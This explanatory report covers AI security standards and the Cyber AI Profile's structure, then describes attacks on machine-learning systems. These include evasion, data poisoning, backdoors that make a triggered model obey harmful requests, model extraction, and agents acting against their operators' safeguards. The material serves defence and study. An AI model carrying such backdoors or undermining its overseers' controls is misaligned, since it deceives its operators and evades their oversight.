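# Security of AI systems and AI used for security: what the standards cover

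## Two meanings of AI security, and the kinds of standard

"AI security" can mean protecting an artificial intelligence system against people who want to fool, corrupt, copy or disable it. It can also mean using AI to protect something else, such as a company's computer network. A standard for one does not cover the other. A US executive order of June 2026, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", involves both. According to Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026), the order directs federal agencies to strengthen AI-enabled cyber defences and to work with private industry on deploying AI securely.

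### A bank with two AI systems

Suppose a bank runs two AI systems. One is a fraud-detection model that scores each card payment, and the bank blocks payments that score above a threshold. Criminals with stolen card details look for payments that will score low. The other system monitors the bank's network traffic and alerts staff when it finds signs of an intruder.

The security work around these systems differs in what the bank wants to protect, from whom, and what part AI plays. When the bank's analysts try to stop criminals from fooling the fraud model, they are protecting the model itself from attackers who submit payments. This is *securing AI*, which means protecting an AI system (its data, model, software and interfaces) against attack. When the staff use the monitoring tool, they are using AI to protect the network from intruders. This is *AI-enabled defence*, which means using AI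 to protect other systems.

Attackers can also use AI. An intruder might have a language model write convincing emails asking the bank's clerks for their passwords. This is an *AI-enabled attack*, meaning any attack in which the attacker uses AI, whether or not the target is an AI system. A criminal could also train a model to search for payments that the bank's fraud model lets through, and defending against that attack would again be securing AI. The US standards agency NIST divides its draft cybersecurity guidelines for AI along the same lines. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Project Overview* describes the three parts as securing AI in the enterprise, using AI to protect the enterprise, and protecting the enterprise from AI.

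These definitions classify tasks, and one product can fall under several of them. The fraud model is also a defence because it protects customers' money, and the monitoring tool is also a target because an intruder who works out which traffic it ignores can avoid detection. The bank therefore has to secure both systems, including the one it bought as a security product. A good detection rate against ordinary intruders is no evidence of how well the tool will detect an intruder who has studied it.

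### What an attacker can reach

An AI system has more parts than the model. For the fraud model they are these:

- Training data: past payments, each with a label of "fraud" or "honest", from which the model learned.
- Weights: the numbers that the model learned, which sit in a file. Whoever copies the file has the core of the model.
- Code and libraries: the program that runs the model, together with any software packages and ready-made models that the bank took from others.
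- Inputs and outputs: the payment records that go in and the scores that come out.
- Connected tools: whatever acts on a score, here the system that blocks cards.

NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning uses a similar list and adds the processes for training, testing and deploying a model. The addition is sensible because someone who can tamper with the test data can get a bad model through its acceptance test without changing the model.

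Some of these parts are easier for outsiders to reach than others. Anyone with a card can supply an input, and sees a crude form of the output when the shop's terminal approves or declines the payment. Getting the weights normally requires a break-in or a dishonest employee. The training data is somewhere in between, because if the bank retrains its model on recent payments, the data will include some of the criminals' own transactions.

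Security specialists usually classify harm by which of three properties an attacker damages: confidentiality, integrity or availability. Each looks a little different in an AI system.

*Confidentiality* means that only authorised people can obtain information. An attacker can breach it by querying the fraud model many times and inferring from the scores something about the customers whose payments trained it. NIST calls this class of harm "privacy compromise". Its taxonomy also puts model theft, the copying of a model by querying it, in this class, even when the victim is a company with a trade secret and no individual's privacy is at stake.

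*Integrity* ordinarily means that nobody has altered data or software without permission. The term is wider for AI models. Apostol Vassilev, of NIST, describes an integrity violation as causing incorrect model output, so if a bank's model scores a stolen card as "honest", that is an integrity failure even if the weights file is unchanged and a routine file check would find nothing wrong.

*Availability* means the system works when people need it. Attackers can reduce it by sending inputs that take a model unusually long to process. If the fraud scores arrive late, the bank must either keep customers waiting at the till or let payments through without a score.

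### Where ordinary IT security stops

Ordinary IT security protects much of an AI system. Encryption, access rights and prompt software updates keep outsiders away from the weights file, the training database and the server. If a bank neglects these measures, a thief can steal its model without knowing anything about machine learning. NIST limits its taxonomy to attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning and leaves attacks on the underlying platform to traditional cybersecurity.

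Attacks of the latter sort can succeed while every ordinary safeguard is working. For example, a criminal might pay with stolen card details. The details are real, so authentication succeeds, and every field in the record has the right format, so the software accepts it. The model then computes a low fraud score, as its weights determine, because the criminal has learned from earlier refusals which amounts and shops look harmless. Nobody has broken in, and the logs show no error. The attacker has used only inputs that the bank permits, and the bank cannot forbid them without also refusing honest customers.

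The model's mistake also has no simple repair, because it comes from the combined effect of the model's weights rather than from a faulty line of code that a programmer can correct. Retraining the model to close one gap may open another. Cryptographers can often prove that a method is secure under stated conditions, but NIST notes that no comparable proofs exist for the widely used machine-learning algorithms, and that many known countermeasures are used because they appear to work in practice. A new attack may still defeat these countermeasures.

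Ordinary measures still have some effect on such an attacker. For instance, a limit on failed payments per card slows the attacker's learning. Practitioners want guidance on how far ordinary practice is enough. NIST lists a request to explain what it meant by "Standard cybersecurity practices apply" among the themes in the public comments on its draft guidelines.

### Who writes the documents

Four organisations produce most of the relevant documents. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is a federation of national standards bodies that publishes standards on almost everything. IEC, the International Electrotechnical Commission, publishes standards for electrical and electronic technology. The two publish jointly on information technology, and those standards carry the prefix "ISO/IEC". NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is an agency of the US Department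 of Commerce, and its AI guidelines are voluntary. ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, is one of three bodies that the EU recognises as makers of European standards.

### "Shall", "should" and certificates

Whether a passage in a standard is binding depends largely on its verb. Under the common rulebook for ISO and IEC drafters (ISO/IEC, 2021), "shall" marks a requirement, which is an objectively verifiable criterion that an organisation has to meet without deviation to claim conformity. "Should" marks a recommendation, a course that the drafters consider particularly suitable without ruling out others. "May" gives permission, and "can" expresses a possibility. "Must" refers only to constraints from outside the document, such as a national law.

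If a standard contained the clause "The organisation should protect training data against tampering", a bank could ignore it and still claim conformity with the standard. If the clause used "shall" instead of "should", the bank would have to meet it to claim conformity.

"Shall" in a standard binds only those who want to claim conformity with it. As ISO/IEC state, a standard does not by itself oblige anyone to follow it; the obligation comes from a law or contract that refers to it. Ignoring a "should" can still be risky. Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015), writing for KAN, a German body that deals with occupational safety standards, warn that after an accident or dispute, judges and business partners could conclude that a firm knew a standard's non-binding content and had to observe it.

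Under the same ISO/IEC rulebook, drafters may not use subjective phrases such as "sufficiently strong" in a requirement, or specify a product's reliability if no known test can verify the claim in a reasonably short time. "The model shall be sufficiently resistant to manipulation" would break the rule. Drafters are also generally supposed to prefer requirements on how a product performs over requirements on how it is made. This is hard to do for AI security while tests of resistance go out of date so quickly. That is probably one reason why standards in this field often require an organisation to assess, document and review, but seldom set a share of attacks that its model must withstand.

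Certification depends on requirements because an auditor needs something to audit against. ANSI's *It's crystal clear. No certification to ISO 26000 guidance standard* (2010) illustrates this by comparing ISO 9001 with ISO 26000. ISO 9001, on quality management, contains requirements, so a certification body can audit a company's management system and issue a certificate. ISO 26000, on social responsibility, gives only guidance, so nobody can hold a valid certificate for it.

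ISO takes no part in the audits and states that it issues no certificates; outside certification bodies do both. A national accreditation body can check that a certification body is competent, but according to ISO's *How to become a certification body*, the certification body decides whether to seek that check. Two certificates for the same standard can therefore deserve different amounts of trust.

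A management system certificate covers how an organisation runs its processes. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* sets out separate requirements for certifying products. For example, certifying a bank's AI management system does not certify its fraud model.

### Six kinds of document

The documents on AI security fall into six kinds, which differ in wording and in whether they allow certification. In the table, a "control" is a specific technical or organisational safeguard that reduces a risk.

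| Kind | What it contains | Wording | Certificate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management system standard | Requirements for how an organisation runs a process, for example ISO/IEC 42001 for AI | "Shall" | Yes, for the organisation |
| Guidance | Advice on how to do something, for example ISO/IEC 27090:2026 on threats to AI systems | "Should" | No |
| Catalogue of controls | Safeguards to choose from, for example NIST's SP 800-53 | Instructions, which bind once the organisation, or a rule that applies to it, has selected them | Not for the catalogue as such |
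| Taxonomy | Names and classes, for example of attacks | Descriptive | No |
| Profile | A selection from a larger framework, fitted to one sector or technology | As in the framework; voluntary in NIST's case | None for NIST's profiles |
| Harmonised standard | A European standard that the European Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal | "Shall" for its requirements, though a company may comply with the law in another way | Depends on the law: sometimes the company's own declaration is enough |

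A document's title does not always show which kind it is. "Framework", for instance, is not a separate kind. NIST's *Advancing Artificial Intelligence* describes the agency's AI Risk Management Framework as voluntary, and it counts as guidance in the table. For ISO and IEC documents, the letters before the number help identify the kind. "TR" stands for Technical Report, which is a collection of information and, under the 2021 ISO/IEC rules, must not contain requirements or recommendations. "TS" stands for Technical Specification, which may contain requirements but is often published because the subject is still developing or the experts have not fully agreed.

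A catalogue of controls is long by design, and no organization adopts all of it. Federal information security rules require US agencies to select controls from NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53, while a private bank can choose whether to use it. NIST is also preparing control overlays for AI, which are selections from the same catalogue adapted to one kind of system.

A taxonomy provides a shared vocabulary. NIST's taxonomy describes attacks and countermeasures, and NIST intends it to inform later standards but states that it has no force of law. A supplier's claim to "comply with" the taxonomy means little, because it sets no requirements to meet.

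Publishers use "profile" in slightly different ways. For ISO/IEC, it is a named combination of options chosen for a particular function. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is a general list of security outcomes, and a "community profile" applies it to the shared interests of a group. NIST has published such profiles for manufacturing, finance and telecommunications. The guidelines for AI, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), are also a community profile, released as a preliminary draft in December 2025. NIST counted more than 1,400 comments, and the project page still lists the status as "Reviewing Comments", so organisations that say they follow the profile are following a text that may change.

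That NIST page is now titled *Cyber SI Profile*. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which NIST is substituting for "artificial intelligence" in its communications because an executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to do so. The order defines the new term as covering the same technologies as the old one, so it doesn't refer specifically to machines cleverer than people. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* points out that earlier documents keep their wording unless somebody amends them, so for some time a search for NIST's work on AI security will need both terms.

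Harmonised standards have the strongest legal effect of the six. A company that follows one is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees has to show why. This presumption comes from the standard's citation in the Official Journal. The letters "EN" in front of a number mean only that a recognised body has adopted the document as a European standard, and many European standards are never cited.

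## How to tell which kind of AI security a document is about

The title of a document rarely settles whether it is about securing AI or about using AI for security, since "AI" and "cybersecurity" appear side by side in both kinds. Four checks usually do:

1. Read the scope clause, or the abstract and introduction if there is no such clause. Look for the systems that the document covers and the people who should use it.
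2. Find the protected asset, meaning whatever would suffer if everyone ignored the advice. In securing AI, the asset is a model, its data, its software or its interfaces. In AI-enabled defence it is usually something else, such as an office network.
3. Find the attacker, and note whether the attacker uses AI. If the text contains no attacker at all, it probably concerns reliability, management or paperwork.
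4. Check whether the controls act on the AI or the AI carries them out. "Limit the number of queries each user can send to the model" acts on the AI. In "Use the model to flag unusual logins", the AI does the protecting.

A document can be about more than one kind of AI security. For example, advice on protecting a chatbot from attackers who use AI to write their messages is about both securing AI and AI-enabled attacks. A scope clause can also be broader than the document's content. If it covers both the security of AI and the use of AI for security, but every control concerns only one of them, the controls are the better guide.

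### Three documents sorted

In August 2026, NIST published a draft *Quick-Start Guide for Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) for CSF Analysis and Reporting* (NIST, 2026). CSF is NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. Someone looking for guidance on securing AI systems could easily download this guide by mistake.

The guide shows staff how to use a generative AI model for some of the document work that the Framework involves. *NIST Releases Draft Guide for AI-Assisted Cybersecurity Framework Analysis* (Vance, 2026) describes the guide's three use cases. In one, the model reviews an organisation's cybersecurity policies. In the others, it drafts a "current profile", which records the Framework outcomes that the organisation achieves now, and a "target profile", which records those it wants to achieve. NIST provides example prompts and files from a fictitious company to practise on. According to TechInformed,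 one example result NIST gives is cutting the time for a first draft from weeks to hours.

The guide is for people who prepare Framework documents. The asset is the organisation as a whole, no attacker is central to the use cases, and the AI does the drafting. The guide is therefore about using AI, at the clerical end of AI-enabled defence, rather than securing it. NIST (2026) supports this reading, stating that the focus was not on AI best practices or cybersecurity guidelines, although the guide notes specific precautions in places. TechInformed lists approved tools, approved inputs and human review. Such precautions can keep confidential files out of unapproved chatbots and catch mistakes in a draft, but they do not protect a model from someone who wants to fool or copy it, so the guide is not evidence that a supplier's model is secure.

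*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft that NIST released on 9 November 2026, is easier to sort. It is about securing AI, because the asset to be protected is the machine-learning system, the main subject is the attacker, and the countermeasures act on the AI. It classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life when the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The draft, which is open for comment until 18 December 2026, has the same title as NIST's 2025 taxonomy. According to NIST's (2026) bulletin, the new draft concentrates on attacks on agentic systems, in which an AI model takes actions instead of only producing answers, and indexes those attacks separately.

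The checks give a less clear result for ten voluntary practices that NIST released in October 2026 with the US National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. According to Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the practices are for developers of the most advanced models. They deal with AI agents that, during training or evaluation, act without instruction in ways that undermine their operators' rules, controls or safeguards. The recommended steps include watching for unexpected activity, shutting it down, confirming containment before the agents resume work, and notifying the government.

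These practices fall outside all three categories, even though their controls act on the AI. They are not about securing AI against an outside attacker, because the agent's own behaviour causes the incident and the assets are the operator's safeguards and human oversight. They are not about AI-enabled attacks either, because nobody is using the agent against anyone. They resemble a security document because they draw on NIST's guidance for handling cyber incidents. Some of the steps would also help if an outsider had taken control of an agent, but following them does not show that a developer's model resists outsiders. NIST plans a further report, IR 8621, that will cover cyber incidents involving AI systems separately from harm caused by misuse or malfunction.

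### "SI" in American titles

Hamin's abstract refers to "SI systems", in line with the September 2026 order that renamed AI "super intelligence" in federal usage. The order covers official correspondence, public communications, websites, reports and policy documents, according to its text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*.

The names of organisations are changing too. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Readers can still find NIST's draft profile on AI by its publication number, IR 8596, but the taxonomy's number has changed from AI 100-2 for the 2025 edition to SP 2400-102 for the new draft. US statutes still use the term "artificial intelligence". MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that the president's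 science adviser had 60 days from the order, until 28 November 2026, to propose a legal definition of super intelligence and assess whether the statutes should change. This report continues to use "AI".

### How the Cyber AI Profile is built

NIST's draft profile needs closer reading, because it covers securing AI, AI-enabled defence and AI-enabled attacks in the same tables. In *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) assume that an organisation already has a cybersecurity programme and describe what AI changes. They deliberately leave "AI" undefined. Their examples include search engines and expert systems as well as large language models, so the Profile also covers older kinds of AI.

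The Profile has three "focus areas", each with a one-word name.

*Secure* covers securing AI systems, their supply chains, and the other systems and data they rely on. The example uses of AI range from forecasting restaurant demand to balancing loads on a power grid. Megas and colleagues argue that weaknesses in AI tend to be harder to identify, verify and diagnose than those in other computer systems, and that some are inherent in the model or its training data.

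*Defend* covers the use of AI for defence, such as a system that picks out the serious alerts from thousands. It also includes simulated attacks for staff training, forecasts of equipment failure, incident reports and help with compliance. NIST's August guide fits under compliance. The document mentions teams that are experimenting with groups of AI agents that look for attacks together and check one another's work. It advises organisations to keep evaluating whether these capabilities are mature enough for their needs.

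*Thwart* is about AI-enabled attacks. Megas and colleagues single out the speed and scale of these attacks and how easily attackers can launch them. Their examples are personalised phishing messages with faked audio or video, malware that ordinary antivirus programs fail to recognise, and AI agents that conduct several phases of an attack, from scouting a network to collecting data. The target in these examples is usually a person or an ordinary computer system, so even a company that uses no AI has work to do under *Thwart*.

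The rest of the structure comes from the Cybersecurity Framework, which sorts security outcomes into six functions:

- Govern: setting and monitoring the organisation's strategy, expectations and policy for cybersecurity risk.
- Identify: understanding what the organisation has and what threatens it.
- Protect: using safeguards.
- Detect: finding and analysing possible attacks.
- Respond: acting on an incident.
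- Recover: restoring what the incident damaged.

Each function divides into categories, and each category into subcategories, 106 in all. The codes follow this order. In DE.CM-01, for example, "DE" stands for Detect, "CM" for continuous monitoring and "01" for the first subcategory, whose outcome is that the organisation monitors its networks for potentially harmful events.

The Profile has one table for each function, with one row for each subcategory. Each row gives the outcome and some general remarks, then has separate columns for Secure, Defend and Thwart. Each of these three columns gives a proposed priority, "sample considerations" on how AI affects the outcome, and references to other publications. The Defend column can also contain "sample opportunities", which are ways AI might help achieve the outcome.

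Priority 1 ("high") marks outcomes to tackle first, priority 2 is "moderate", and priority 3 is "foundational", which Megas and colleagues say does not mean low priority. They describe the ratings as subjective, based on observations in the field, expert judgement or both. A rating of 1 is an informed opinion about urgency, not proof that a safeguard works, and an organisation may reasonably choose a different order.

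Many cells contain the phrase "Standard cybersecurity practices apply", which puzzled commenters. According to the draft's reading instructions, it means that no considerations unique to that focus area were identified and that the existing security programme is sufficient for AI systems. The phrase often appears beside a high priority. For example, the Thwart column has priority 1 for choosing, planning and tracking responses to risk (ID.RA-06), with the explanation that AI has raised the threat while the controls remain the same. Priority 1 can therefore mean applying standard practices sooner.

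The phrase is less convincing in the row on stored data (PR.DS-01). The general remarks there mention poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts training data, but describe the countermeasures as the same as for other software and name encryption and backups. Those measures work against an intruder who breaks into the database, but they do little for a bank whose fraud model learns from recent payments, some of which criminals made to mislead it, because the bank would encrypt and back up the misleading records along with the legitimate ones. The row on inventories of data (ID.AM-07) is more useful here because it recommends tracking where training data came from and how it has changed.

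### Two rows compared

The table summarizes what Megas and colleagues give for each focus area. The rows on monitoring networks and on assessing threats show how much the work can differ between areas.

| Outcome | Secure | Defend | Thwart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor networks for potentially harmful events (DE.CM-01) | Priority 2. Log and monitor AI traffic separately, so that staff can tell whether a human or an AI caused an event. | Priority 1. Use AI to flag anomalies, connect suspicious behaviour and check defensive actions. Make sure AI agents remain effective over time. | Priority 1. Standard practices apply, with a pointer to Defend. |
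| Record the likely impact and likelihood of threats (ID.RA-04) | Priority 1. Consider adversarial input, data leakage, data poisoning, feedback loops that amplify errors, and concept drift. | Priority 1. Consider the risks of using AI for defence: data leakage, overreliance and excessive agency. | Priority 1. Expect AI-enabled attacks to exploit existing weaknesses and help attackers find more. Give priority to risk analysis and fixing vulnerabilities. |

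In the network row, the bank would do two different jobs. Under Secure, it would separate its fraud model's traffic from its employees' traffic. If the fraud system contacted an unfamiliar server, staff could then see that the connection came from the AI system and not from a person. Under Defend, the bank would use its monitoring tool to search all the traffic for intruders. A certificate or test for the monitoring tool would not show whether anyone keeps separate logs for the fraud model.

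The Defend cell also contains the claim that AI spots unusual patterns faster than humans and other automated tools. It cites publications but gives no detection rate or false alarm rate. The bank would need both figures before relying on a particular product, because a tool that spots intruders quickly can still raise more false alarms than the bank's staff can handle.

All three columns have the same priority in the row on threats, but the work again differs. Adversarial input, under Secure, is input an attacker has crafted to make the model go wrong. Excessive agency, under Defend, means an AI system has more freedom to act than its task requires, as when a monitoring agent can disconnect any computer in the bank without asking. Under Thwart, the bank would mainly need to find and repair weaknesses in its ordinary software faster than before.

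The Secure cell includes some problems that involve no attacker, such as concept drift, which happens when the world changes and a model's training no longer fits it. If customers start buying more from foreign shops, the bank's model may flag honest payments as fraud even though no one has interfered with it. Drift belongs in a risk assessment, but a supplier that monitors only for drift has not dealt with attacks.

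Data poisoning does involve an attacker, and the same cell mentions it. But the draft is voluntary, so it doesn't require anyone to test for data poisoning, and the cell contains no specific safeguard against it. NIST intends its control overlays to give more detailed help with implementation.

### When the defence is also a target

The bank's monitoring tool needs work under both Secure and Defend, and the column headings don't fully separate the two kinds of security. For example, the Defend cell on managing credentials (PR.AA-01) lists an opportunity for AI to flag unusual logins, but it also includes a recommendation to give each AI defence agent its own traceable identity, which is a control on the AI itself. A reader therefore has to apply the last of the four checks to individual sentences as well as to columns.

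Several other Defend cells cover attacks on the defence itself. Megas and colleagues advise organisations to identify which of their defences rely on AI and to protect those from manipulation with human checks and confidence thresholds, which set the minimum certainty an AI output must reach before anyone acts on it (GV.OC-05). They also recommend planning for threats that directly attack or mislead defensive systems (ID.RA-03). In daily operation, staff should watch AI systems for odd behaviour, such as unexpected file changes, that may be a sign of manipulation (DE.CM-09).

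For the bank, this could mean that the monitoring tool may raise an alert by itself but needs a person's approval to cut off a branch office. Otherwise an intruder who could make normal traffic look hostile might get the bank to shut down its own branch. Human approval protects less against an intruder who makes hostile traffic look normal, because then there is no alert to review. The bank would need another way to notice the intrusion, such as a second detector that works differently.

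The row on resilience (PR.IR-03) shows why it helps to read the columns together. The Defend entry, with priority 1, recommends hardening the model, combining several models, and switching automatically to a trusted earlier version if something goes wrong. The Secure entry, with priority 2, adds that earlier versions may share the same weakness and that a resistant replacement may be hard to build. For example, an intruder may find a pattern of traffic that the bank's detector ignores. Going back to last month's detector won't help if that version ignores the pattern too. A fallback of a different type, such as a set of fixed rules, may catch less overall but is less likely to fail in the same way.

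The Defend column also does not list every way to secure an AI defence. According to the reading instructions, its considerations relate only to the opportunities it lists. In the row on inventories of data, for example, the Defend cell covers using AI to find and label an organisation's data. The Secure cell contains the advice on recording the origin of training data and on modified data as a possible sign of poisoning. A bank that read only the Defend column, because it had bought the detector as a security product, could overlook the detector's own training data.

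### What the workshop raised, and where the draft stands

*Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (IR 8607), by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, summarizes a January 2026 meeting about the draft. Participants commented on attack surfaces and inconsistent terms, among other things.

An attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can try to enter or influence a system, and it varies greatly between AI systems. The Profile's Secure column on threats (ID.RA-03) describes language-model systems that operate autonomously and sometimes have permission to run arbitrary code. Someone who manipulates such a system may get it to run code of the attacker's choosing, while someone who fools the bank's fraud model only gets a wrong score. Advice for "AI systems" in general can easily be excessive for the fraud model and inadequate for the language-model system.

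The draft also uses terms inconsistently. In its list of uses for AI in defence, "adversarial training" means realistic exercises for security staff, but in the row on resilience it means training a model on deceptive inputs so that it learns to handle them. If a company claims to do "adversarial training", a customer would have to ask whether the company trains its people or its models. The draft's glossary could have defined the term, but it is still empty and is due to be filled in in later drafts.

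The next version, which NIST calls the initial public draft, had not appeared on the NIST project page by 14 November 2026. NIST held three more online working sessions between 28 April and 12 May 2026, on changing the Profile's elements, extending its technical content and making it easier to use. The layout may also change, because NIST had asked reviewers whether to present the three focus areas separately instead of side by side. Citations of a priority or row from the Profile should therefore include the draft's date, December 2025, along with the code.

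## The attacks a standard would have to cover

A document about securing AI can still leave out the attack a reader is worried about. A standard on protecting training data, for example, may contain nothing on copying a model through its public interface. The table lists seven attacks to look for. For each, readers should check separately whether the document names the attack, whether it requires anyone to address it, and whether anyone has tested the protection.

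The last column covers access control, which means the passwords, permissions and locks that limit who can open a file or use a service. Access control helps much more against some of these attacks than others, though many organisations would start with it. "Use" in the table means the period after training, when the finished model receives inputs.

| Attack | What the attacker wants | Access needed | Stage | Property violated | Why access control may not stop it |
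|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | A wrong output for a chosen input | Permission to submit inputs | Use | Integrity | Any customer may submit such inputs |
| Data poisoning | A model that misbehaves as the attacker wants | A way to add or change some training data | Training | Integrity or availability | Developers often collect data from outsiders |
| Model extraction | A copy of the model's behaviour or parameters | Queries and the resulting outputs | Use | Confidentiality | The attacker has a working account |
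| Weight theft | An exact copy of the model | The files that hold the weights | From training onwards | Confidentiality | The thief may be an insider, or have an insider's login |
| Membership inference | To learn whether a certain record was in the training data | Queries, plus the record in question | Use | Confidentiality | Permitted outputs reveal the answer |
| Model inversion | To reconstruct what the training data looked like | Queries, sometimes the weights | Use | Confidentiality | Locking the database does not remove what the model learned from it |
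| Prompt injection | To make a language model act against its operator's or user's wishes | A prompt, or any text that the model will read | Use | Any of the three | The model acts with its own permissions |

### Evasion

In an evasion attack, someone crafts an input so that a trained model gives a wrong output. Suppose *f* is the model and *x* is an honest input. The attacker looks for a change δ such that

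f(x + δ) = t, with ‖δ‖ as small as possible.

Here *t* is the output the attacker wants, and ‖δ‖ is the size of the change. If the attacker would accept any wrong output, the condition becomes f(x + δ) ≠ f(x).

This description of the problem comes largely from research on image recognition, as described in NIST's 2025 taxonomy, which Hamin wrote with Apostol Vassilev and four others. A change to a photograph is "small" if people do not notice it. Payments need a different definition, because a criminal can vary the amount, the shop or the time of day only if the payment is still valid and worth making. The taxonomy notes a similar difficulty with network traffic and computer programs, where methods developed for images tend to produce inputs that could not exist.

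The search for δ is easiest in a *white-box* attack, where the attacker has the weights and can calculate which change to the input moves the output most. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker sees only the outputs and has to find that change by trying variations. Recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to NIST, and some work even when the model returns only a final decision such as "approved" or "declined". Attackers can also train a substitute model, find inputs that fool it, and try them on the real model. These inputs often fool both, so keeping the weights secret does not prevent evasion.

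Real attackers do not necessarily use any of this mathematics. NIST describes a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of a commercial system that detects phishing pages, which are fake web pages for stealing passwords. The system passed pages it was unsure about to human analysts. Among 4,600 such pages, the researchers found 100 that someone had altered to fool the detector, using simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring images. The figures do not give a success rate, because a page that fooled the detector completely would not have been in the sample. They do suggest that a test using only sophisticated attacks could miss the ones a company is likely to face.

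NIST's other main example is ID.me, a face-recognition service that several US states used to check claims for unemployment benefits. ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, some of them using masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. Many of these attempts may have failed.

### Data poisoning

Data poisoning means altering training data so that the trained model misbehaves as the attacker wants. Sometimes the attacker just wants the model to perform badly. In an early experiment on spam filters, researchers added spam messages full of ordinary words to the training data, and the filter began to block legitimate mail. In *targeted* poisoning, the attacker changes the output for a few chosen cases. In a *backdoor* attack, the model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase, that the attacker planted during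 training. Accuracy tests will usually reveal a general drop in performance, but they can easily miss a backdoor because the testers do not know the trigger.

The attacker needs some influence over the training data, but not necessarily over the labels. For example, the bank decides which of the criminals' payments to label as fraud. NIST calls an attack without control over the labels *clean-label* poisoning.

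NIST considers poisoning difficult to carry out in the real world, and its list of documented cases is short. Twitter users corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, in less than 24 hours in 2016. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to mislead its spam filter. In another case, someone submitted altered samples from a family of malicious software to a virus-sharing platform, which caused VirusTotal to misclassify that family. All these systems kept learning from material that outsiders sent them, so the attackers did not have to break in.

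Large language models learn from text that developers gather from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier research on poisoning this text assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of it. Under that assumption, the attack becomes harder as models grow, because larger models train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by training 72 language models from scratch.

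The team trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights), on about 20 tokens of text per parameter (a token is a word or part of one). They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set, meant to train the model to write gibberish whenever a certain trigger appeared. They trained each combination three times, with different random starting points.

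The researchers compared the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is high when text is incoherent, and they counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 for every size of model. With 100 documents, they saw no successful attack.

For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Under the older assumption that an attacker must control a certain share of the text, such as 0.1%, the attack would have needed roughly 155,000 documents of the same average length.

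Souly and colleagues found much the same with a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They also used fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specific dataset, to add a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the team increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Without the trigger, the poisoned model performed about as well on standard tests as one without a backdoor.

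This does not mean that 250 web pages would compromise a commercial chatbot. The researchers put the documents into the training sets themselves, but a real attacker would have to get them past a developer's collection methods and filters. They also did not test whether such backdoors survive the safety training that developers normally give a model afterwards. In one of their experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The behaviours they tested were simple, and the largest model was small by current standards. The figure of 250 also cannot be applied to a fraud model that learns from payment records.

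The study is still a good reason to distrust any safeguard that only limits the percentage of bad data. In a dataset of 250 million documents, a limit of one in a million would allow 250 poisoned ones.

### Model extraction

Model theft means obtaining a working copy of a model without permission. One way to do it is *model extraction*, in which the thief queries the model and uses the answers to build a copy. The thief chooses inputs x₁ to xₙ, records the outputs of the target model *f*, and trains another model *g* to make

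L(g(x₁), f(x₁)) + … + L(g(xₙ), f(xₙ))

as small as possible, where *L* measures how far two outputs disagree. A small total means only that the copy matches the target on the inputs the thief has tried. The copy's value depends on how well it also matches on new inputs.

NIST cites proofs that extracting an exact copy of a model is impossible and that even recovering a functionally equivalent one is "NP-hard", which means that nobody knows an efficient method that works in all cases. These limits give the owner little protection, because an approximate copy may be enough for a competitor. It can also help an attacker with evasion, since the attacker can experiment on it without the owner noticing.

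Some methods recover a model's parameters instead of its behaviour. Carlini and colleagues used queries to obtain one layer of several commercial language models, along with the width of their internal layers. This information describes only a small part of a language model, but the companies had not intended to reveal it.

The best public figures on large-scale extraction come from Anthropic, which says it was a victim. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of its Claude models through *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek.

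The totals average around 700 exchanges per account. A busy customer could easily produce that many, so a limit on each account might not have caught the copying. Anthropic says it noticed patterns across accounts, such as repetitive prompts, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Closing accounts was not enough either, because the laboratories bought access through resellers who replaced each closed account with a new one. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

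According to Just Security, three leading US developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, disclosed extraction attacks in February 2026. OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs.

These are accusations by companies with an interest in the matter. Anthropic says it identified the laboratories with high confidence from network addresses, data about the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies, but it did not publish the underlying records. It also uses the episode to argue for US export controls on chips. More importantly for anyone designing a safeguard, the disclosure gives the scale of the effort, sixteen million exchanges, but not how closely the resulting models match Claude.

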